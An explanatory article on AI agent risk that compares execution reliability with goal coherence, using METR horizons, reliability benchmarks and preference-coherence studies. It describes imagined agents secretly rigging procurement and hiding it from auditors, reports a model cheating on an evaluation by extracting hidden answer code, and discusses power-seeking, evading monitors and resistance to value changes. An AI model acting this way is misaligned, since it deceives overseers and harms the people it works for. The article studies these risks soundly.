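# Unreliable execution and incoherent goals as separate limits on the danger of AI agents

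## Why an AI agent's failings might limit its danger

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, often with software tools, to complete a task. People who study AI risk worry that a capable agent might carry out a harmful plan that nobody asked for. Two failings in the agent itself, low execution reliability and low goal coherence, could stop such a plan. Execution reliability is how dependably an agent's actions achieve its current aim. An agent that lacks it may keep the same aim throughout but make mistakes in pursuing it. Goal coherence is how far an agent's aims agree with one another and stay the same across situations and over time. An agent that lacks it may act skilfully while its aims change from one situation to the next. An observer who sees only that the plan failed can easily mistake one failing for the other.

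AI agents are already ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, and companies use agents for work such as software engineering, research and customer service.

### How a language model produces actions

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the software around the model: tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model. Engineers call this software scaffolding.

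*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) divides an agent's work into rounds. At the start of each round, the scaffolding assembles the context, which is everything the model receives: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of earlier actions. The model generates text from this context. The scaffolding then extracts an action from the text, such as a database query, and executes it. The result goes into the context for the next round.

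The model generates its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can usually choose. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. This draw is called sampling. The chosen token joins the context, and the model scores the vocabulary again.

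Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example of a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action.

| Next action | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
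| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and does something else in the rest, although the customer's message is the same every time. A different draw often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change everything an agent does afterward, because each action returns a result that later steps build on. Even a small difference in text can matter. For example, one run of a data agent might query a database for records marked "active", while another might also include those marked "pending".

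An agent's runs can differ even at temperature zero, when the decoder normally takes the top-scoring token every time. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a score. Commercial services process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the resulting differences to cases where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, so that a tiny change flips the choice. The web pages, databases and people that a working agent deals with also differ from one run to the next.

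The scores also depend on the whole context, so a token that is almost certain after one set of instructions may be very unlikely after another. Repeated runs of one prompt mostly show the variation from random sampling, so they reveal little about how a different prompt would change the probabilities. Many mistakes aren't due to chance at all. A model that has learned a wrong rule for converting currencies, for example, may repeat the error in every run.

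### Misalignment and power-seeking

An agent is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a stock-market example to separate misaligned behaviour from incompetence. If a system built to make money loses it by mispredicting a share price, the designer did not intend the loss, but the system's behaviour was not misaligned because it was pursuing the right objective. Carlsmith likens incompetence to an employee who gives a bad presentation and misalignment to one who steals from the company. A misaligned system can be very good at what it does. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated to the old spot. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous method for deciding whether a given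 failure comes from a system's objectives, and doubts that the line will always be easy to draw.

Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep resources and control in ways nobody authorised. Carlsmith imagines a misaligned system in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns. That is harmful, but the operators can notice the fault and correct it. A system that resisted being taken off the grid, or broke into other computers to get more processing power, would be working against the correction. The main reason to expect such behaviour is that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for a very wide range of objectives, an idea known as instrumental convergence. OpenAI saw a rudimentary case when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The players learned to take control of blocks and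 ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. In a later essay, Carlsmith judges that earlier versions of this argument, including the one in the 2021 report, were too vague. An agent may have some reason to seek power and still have better options, given the chance of failure and any inhibitions from its training.

### Task goals and standing goals

Under Carlsmith's practical standard, an agent has aims if it uses a model of the world to select actions that promote certain outcomes, or does something close enough to this that people can predict its behaviour on that basis. The standard does not require the agent to have feelings or experiences, and it does not specify where an aim comes from or how long it lasts.

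A task goal is an aim someone gives the agent for one task, usually in its instructions, such as finding the cheapest supplier of 400 office chairs. A standing goal is an aim the agent brings to many tasks, whether or not anyone told it to. An agent can have task goals without having any important standing goals. Carlsmith similarly notes in a footnote that a system may plan towards an objective once it has a task, yet have no ongoing objectives when it has no task.

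Standing goals are not bad in themselves, and developers deliberately train some into their models, such as avoiding harm. But the goal a model learns may be broader than its developers intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose version of "harmlessness" includes minimising harm in the distant future, which gives it a reason to care about events long after a conversation has ended.

The distinction matters for danger mainly because of time. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into other computers and use them, even if the extra processing power would help in principle. Task goals can also be long-term, and Carlsmith gives the example of helping a company grow over the next five years. But many agents do one short job after another. A harmful plan that spans dozens of these jobs needs something to keep it going from one to the next, and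 a standing goal could do that without human instruction.

### What a long harmful plan requires

The most serious worry about power-seeking is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for it: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in leading models, also treats capability and propensity as separate requirements. Executing plans well is one of the capabilities, and having a lasting harmful aim is part of the propensity.

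Loss of control would probably take a long series of actions. The agent would have to work without help for an extended period, hide what it was doing from monitors and get around people's attempts to stop it. It could make an error at any step. It can recover from some errors, such as mistyping a password, by trying again, but others would end the plan by alerting someone who then looks at everything else the agent has done. A longer plan has more chances for an error that exposes the agent, unless it can notice and fix its mistakes in time.

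Carlsmith's conditions for the standard kind of power-seeking also include "adequate execution coherence", which requires the agent to carry out the plan it has chosen and not abandon or undermine it in pursuit of other priorities. People often fall short of this, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Despite the word "execution", the condition is about competing priorities, so an agent could meet it perfectly and still do the work badly. Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet it, at least in a weak form.

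Execution is improving quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, found that agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but that the length of the tasks they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this length by the time human testers need for the same work. It published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's earlier chart had shown a doubling every four months, and that the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design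 new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

This unevenness affects harmful plans because they tend to mix the two kinds of work. An agent might have to fill in purchase orders correctly, which a computer can check, and also guess which orders will make an auditor suspicious, which takes judgment.

### Two procurement agents

Two imaginary agents, A and B, buy goods for a large company. For each contract they write the specification, invite suppliers to bid, score the bids and recommend a winner. Their task goal, set by managers, is to get the best value for money. Both also have an unintended aim of steering contracts to one supplier. To do this on a large scale, an agent would have to keep writing specifications that suit the supplier, leaving strong competitors off the invitation list, tilting the scoring and producing justifications that satisfy the auditors.

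Agent A is always trying to get the supplier chosen, whatever the contract and whatever stage it has reached. It often botches a step, but it tries again on the next contract. Sometimes it invites a competitor it was trying to exclude, or adds up the scores wrongly so that the favoured bid comes second. In one case it leaves a note about the supplier in a folder that the auditors can read.

Agent B rarely makes mistakes, but it has the aim only in some contexts. When it writes specifications, it skilfully tailors them to the supplier. When it scores bids, it ranks them on their merits, and the supplier often loses. If an auditor asks about a specification, B explains plainly that the wording favours one bidder. B's scoring and answers undo its earlier work for the supplier, but they aren't errors, because in those contexts B is doing exactly what the managers asked.

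Agent A's aim is a standing goal in the full sense, while agent B's is a patchy one that returns with a certain kind of work and is otherwise absent. Neither agent got the aim from its instructions. If a manager had told them to prefer the supplier for three months because of a bulk discount, the supplier might have won just as many contracts, but the preference would have been a task goal and nobody would call the agents misaligned. Real agents are unlikely to match either case so neatly, and one agent could easily have both failings at once.

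A and B may currently look much alike to the company. In both cases, the supplier wins a few contracts it should have lost, and the larger scheme never succeeds. A manager might conclude that both agents are too unreliable to be dangerous, without looking into it further.

Suppose the developers release better versions of both agents. If A makes fewer mistakes but keeps the same aim, the main obstacle to its scheme disappears. B already made few mistakes, so greater accuracy alone would change little, and it would still write slanted specifications and then score the bids fairly. But developers may be unable to improve accuracy alone. The training that makes an agent better at long tasks might also make its aims more uniform, and B might then favor the supplier in every context or buy honestly in every context. So even if both agents fail at the same plan today, the reason each one fails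 may affect what it does when it improves.

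## Unreliable execution of a steady aim

Agent A, the procurement agent that always aims to make the same supplier win, fails because it makes mistakes. The mistakes protect the company only while A keeps making them, so that protection depends on how often they happen and whether they are random.

### Reliability and average accuracy

Most agent benchmarks report average accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right, often from a single run of each task. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in execution reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success each time it attempts any task. A company can learn which tasks the first agent handles and give it only those, but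 it can't do this with the second.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, take their definition of reliability from engineering. In this definition, a system is reliable if it performs its intended function dependably for a stated period under stated conditions, and there is evidence that it does. Changing the model, the prompt or the tools may invalidate that evidence.

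That definition refers to what the designers intended, whereas execution reliability refers to whatever aim the agent has at the time. When A rigs a contract for its favourite supplier, an engineer would record a failure, but A has executed its own aim well. Ordinary benchmarks measure how well agents do what people tell them to do. They are a guide to how well A would carry out its scheme only if the same skills carry over to an aim nobody gave it. The skill of filling in forms surely does, but ordinary benchmarks don't test how well an agent can hide evidence from an auditor.

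### A plan with many steps

Suppose a plan has *n* steps and fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of success is the chance that the first step works, times the chance that the second works once the first has, and so on to the end. If every step has the same chance *p* of working, whatever happened before it, the product is

*P*(success) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

In A's scheme, each contract takes four steps: a slanted specification, a short invitation list, tilted scoring and a justification for the auditors. Many mistakes lose the supplier only one contract. A few, such as the note that A left in a folder the auditors can read, could end the whole scheme. Let *p* be the chance that A completes a step without a mistake that could end the scheme, and suppose the scheme covers 30 contracts, or 120 steps.

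| Chance of getting through one step | One contract (4 steps) | 30 contracts (120 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 92% | 9% |
| 99% | 96% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 89% |

At 98% reliability per step, A usually gets through a single contract but has less than a one in ten chance of completing the scheme. At 99.9%, it would probably complete the scheme. A manager who looked at one contract at a time would see only a modest improvement, from 92% to 99.6%.

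The formula also gives the length of plan that an agent can finish half the time, which is *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*, or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step and 138 steps at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the plan, however small the error rate already is.

### Half-lives

Toby Ord, a philosopher, applied the same reasoning to METR's measurements in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the time skilled professionals take to complete it, usually averaged over those who succeed. METR fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths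 at which the curve crosses those percentages. Time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. It is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

Ord's model assumes a constant hazard: for each minute that a human would need, the agent runs the same risk of a failure that ends the attempt. The chance of success then falls by half over a fixed length of task, much as a radioactive substance decays. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is this half-life,

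*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is *p*ⁿ with minutes of human work in place of steps. The half-life *h* equals the 50% horizon, and the horizon for any other success rate *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*). The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth of it. An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time could do 39-minute tasks at 80% reliability, but only tasks of less than two minutes at 99%. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well and suggested that this is because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. Ord left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of task.

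The evidence since then is mixed. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than predicted. The shape of METR's curve may partly explain the gap. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note from METR, reports that the curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Changes that large would more than close the gap for GPT-5.

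Minutes of human work are also a flawed measure of an agent's risk of failure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, although a constant hazard would make the longer tasks about fifteen times as risky. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. A half-life may still usefully summarize how an agent does on long tasks, but the hazard is clearly not the same for every minute.

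This uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that matter most for a secret plan, where one visible mistake may end the plan. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends.

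### Where independence fails

Errors are often not independent, so an average can be misleading in either direction. On METR tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time. But METR found that it always succeeded on around a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks.

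Much of GPT-5's failure therefore came from tasks it couldn't do at all, and less of it from bad luck. Statisticians would call the part of the error that repeats in every run bias, and the scatter between runs variance. A's scheme will fail every time if it includes even one step of a kind that A always gets wrong. If A can do every step, the scheme may be far more likely to succeed than A's average success rate suggests.

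For example, suppose many companies use A. Half of them run purchasing software that A uses without ever making a revealing mistake. At the other half, A makes such a mistake in 4% of steps. Across all companies, A avoids these mistakes in 98% of steps on average, for which the table gives a 9% chance of completing 120 steps. In fact, A would always complete the scheme at the first group of companies and almost never at the second, so it would succeed about 50% of the time overall. An investigator who knew only the average would badly underestimate the danger.

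Correlated errors also weaken checks. Suppose one copy of a model misses 10% of the mistakes in a document, and a second copy reviews the same document. If they err independently, only 1% of the mistakes get past both. But Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates gives too low a figure. If the second copy misses exactly what the first one missed, 10% still get through. This is a problem for a company that uses one copy of A to audit another, and equally for a harmful plan that relies on several copies to catch one another's mistakes.

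Recovery is the other big exception. The formula treats every failed step as final, but checking and retrying can rescue many of them.

### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service worker and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the others.

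They used twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Compare accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is in its result |
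| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Have a language model review the agent's work |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which its stated confidence is 80%. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures, and the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so most of the variation between runs came from sources other than sampling, such as rounding of scores. They warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they are at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

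Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the ordinary idea of reliability. If *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* in which the agent succeeds, then

*C* = (1/*T*) × Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The scale is symmetrical, so one success scores the same as four, and an agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect score. The metric therefore means little without accuracy alongside it. Of the two agents that are 60% accurate, the steady one would score 1. The erratic one would average about 0.23 with five runs per task, because luck alone would give it the same result in most or all runs of some tasks. The metric measures within-context variation, meaning differences between repeated runs of the same prompt in the same context.

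Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. They handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

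Calibration and rule-following improved faster. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers left safety out of the overall score so that good average behaviour could not hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs its own measure because current agents are far from that limit. This is a fair point for a company deciding what to deploy, but the flat reliability scores are little reassurance about the danger from A. The researchers designed the metrics to separate reliability from accuracy, and *p* in the step formula is closer to accuracy. If A went from completing 60% of the scheme's steps to completing 95%, it would be much more dangerous even if its consistency hardly changed.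 Part of the overall score also depends on things that matter little to a scheme's success, such as the order of actions and the cost of each run.

Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures, could matter more than it seems. An agent with this ability can hand a refund request to a human when it is likely to fail. A could also use it to leave a closely watched contract alone and tamper with an easier one. Recent models have generally become better at discrimination on τ-bench, but some of the newest have become worse at it on GAIA.

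None of the twelve metrics measures an agent's goals directly. Rabanser and colleagues place value alignment outside their scope and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing aims its users never intended. Agent A could score very well if it no longer made mistakes, and so could agent B if it always wrote a slanted specification and always scored the bids fairly. The compliance metric would detect either agent's behavior only if someone had written a rule against it, and even then it would not show whether the agent broke the rule by accident.

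### Execution in late 2026

On METR's tasks, horizons have grown from hours to days in little more than a year. GPT-5 set a record of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. METR's update of 20 November added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a 40-hour week is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours under a constant hazard, or about seven hours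 at the ratio METR found for GPT-5.

The individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

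Cheating can affect an agent's measured horizon for reasons that have little to do with skill. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as failures lowers the horizon, even though an agent that finds and uses a hidden answer may be executing very well.

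METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the messier jobs that the company's researchers hand to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures, which are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without help.

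| Time a human would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the rise may not come from better models, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned what to delegate. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If a project needed one task of each type and their outcomes were independent, it would succeed only about 20% of the time.

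OpenAI's figures also allow a rough test of the half-life model. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Agents that completed 46% of the shorter tasks should therefore have completed about 21% of the longer ones, but they completed 35%. For March, the model predicts 5%, but the actual figure was 13%. Failures may cluster in certain tasks, as GPT-5's did, or researchers may delegate a long task only when they expect it to go well. Either way, extrapolating from short tasks with *p*ⁿ would have underestimated these agents' ability to do long tasks.

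Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam extrapolated METR's results using a general index of model capabilities and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, a figure METR never measured. Naam's estimate for the work inside OpenAI is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Even when Naam matches the models on both sides of the comparison, the ratio is still 33.

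A smaller test supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Poor execution therefore still protects people against some plans more than others. An agent that tries to break into a computer system can usually tell at once whether a step has worked, so METR's long horizons are probably the better guide to its abilities. A's scheme depends on guessing what an auditor will notice, and A may learn that it guessed wrong only when the auditor opens an investigation. The lower success rates reported by OpenAI and Epoch are more relevant to that kind of work, though OpenAI's rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

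## Goals that change with the context

Agent B, the procurement agent that slants specifications towards one supplier and then scores the bids fairly, makes few mistakes, but its scheme fails because its aims conflict. An agent's goals can be incoherent in three ways. Its preferences may contradict one another within a single context. They may be consistent within each context but differ between contexts, as B's do. Or the agent may begin a long run with the goal it was given and gradually move away from it, which researchers call goal drift. Different experiments test each kind of incoherence, and some examine standing goals while others examine only task goals.

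### What does not count as incoherence

An agent can have many goals and still be coherent. A human buyer may care about price, quality and delivery time, and weigh them differently for office chairs than for medical equipment. The buyer is coherent as long as these weights fit together, so that one purchase doesn't defeat the purpose of another. This standard needs some care, because a complicated enough goal can describe any behaviour. Someone could say that agent B has a single goal, to slant specifications and score bids fairly. That description fits everything B has done so far, but it doesn't help predict what B would do in a new context, such as renegotiating a contract. It also hides that B's fair scoring defeats the only purpose its slanted specifications could serve.

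An agent can change course for a good reason without being incoherent. If the favoured supplier's factory burns down, an agent that wants value for money should switch suppliers, and its aim stays the same. In practice it can be hard to say whether a reason was good. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence with one that pursues a mistaken reading of what its commanders want, and concludes that telling such cases apart is an open problem. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by changing something that gives the agent no reason to choose differently, such as the order of two options. A different choice is weaker evidence of incoherence the more relevant the change is to the decision.

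Weakness of will is a further possibility. In the 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, the philosopher Donald Davidson describes someone who has just settled into bed after a hard day and remembers their unbrushed teeth. The person decides that, on the whole, it would be better to stay in bed, then gets up and brushes anyway. The person brushes competently while still judging that staying in bed would be better. Carlsmith's condition of "adequate execution coherence" is meant to exclude this. Another philosopher, Richard Holton, uses "weakness of will" for giving up a resolution too easily, which is closer to goal drift because the intention itself changes. To find Davidson's kind of weakness in an AI agent, a researcher would need evidence of what the agent judges best that doesn't come from its actions. The most obvious source is the reasoning that many models write out before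 they act, though it may not be reliable.

### Rankings that contradict one another

Preferences contradict one another when no single ranking fits them all. The simplest case is a cycle, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In theory, a trader could exploit a cycle to drain an agent of money, which is called a money pump. If a model compares every pair of outcomes and never produces a cycle, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the model always picks the outcome with the higher number.

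*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models develop orderly preferences of this kind as they get larger. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed pairs of them to 23 models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

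They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*), the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) ÷ √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks *x* about 76% of the time. The researchers estimated the averages and variances from the model's choices and treated a good fit as a sign of coherence.

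Larger models fitted the formula better and produced fewer cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, the utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which is reassuring, but they were also less inclined to accept future changes to their own values. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

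Nobody instructed the models to have these preferences, so the findings bear on standing goals, not task goals. The connection is loose, however, because a tendency to pick the parrot when asked is very different from an aim that an agent pursues from one job to the next.

### Small improvements as a test

A model's preferences could be free of cycles on a fixed list of outcomes and still not extend sensibly to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by gradually improving outcomes from the same list. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

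They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which gave a "value ladder" of seven steps. A ladder about a generator, for example, might run from a poor-quality one to an excellent one. Human reviewers corrected some of the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the steps were in the right order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. If *p*₁ is the share of comparisons that the lowest step wins against a given statement, and *p*₇ the share that the highest step wins, a coherent model should satisfy

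*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

They give the example of a model with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. It fails, because it chose the fifth step slightly less often than the fourth. Each model produced 3,000 such curves, and its monotonicity score is the percentage that never fall. These are the scores of the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, meaning with and without time to write out their thinking before they answered:

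| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply increase with size. They suggest that distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model's preferences more coherent. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 percentage points, but it hardly helped Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it, so the benefit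 may not be general.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. The contradictions appeared when they compared each step with a third outcome. A model might pick an excellent generator over a good one, yet pick only the good one over the same alternative.

The monotonicity score fails a whole curve for a single small dip, although on average a curve that moved in only one direction fitted the win rates closely. It also passes flat curves. Because the researchers swapped the order of the options, a model that always answered "A" would produce a 50% win rate at every step and get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves, so its top score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements. Some of the detailed results also come from very few ladders. For example, the models did poorly on religion, but only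 one of the 100 ladders was about it.

Later evidence supports a link between capability and coherence on the older measure. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on choices between tasks and found that cycles became rarer as capability increased. This is compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' finding, because more capable models may contradict themselves less on a fixed list without responding any more consistently to small improvements. Cycles probably matter more to how dangerous an agent is, since an agent that wanted to steer contracts to a supplier could confuse two nearly equal ways of doing it and still do a great deal of harm.

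### One noisy ranking or several

The remaining contradictions might arise because a model has one ranking and sometimes departs from it at random, or because it switches between several rankings that are each consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, favour the second explanation. They compare a model to a group of voters. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The majority has a cycle that no voter has. In the same way, if a model uses ranking *k* with probability *π*ₖ, and that ranking gives option *i* a chance *p*ₖ(*i*, *j*) of beating option *j*, the overall chance that the model picks *i* is

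*P*(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ *π*ₖ × *p*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

and these overall chances can form a cycle.

The researchers gave seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the moral dilemmas, a runaway car must hit one of two people. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the contradictions in any model. When the researchers tested predictions on choices they had held back, several rankings did at least as well as one in most cases, and often better.

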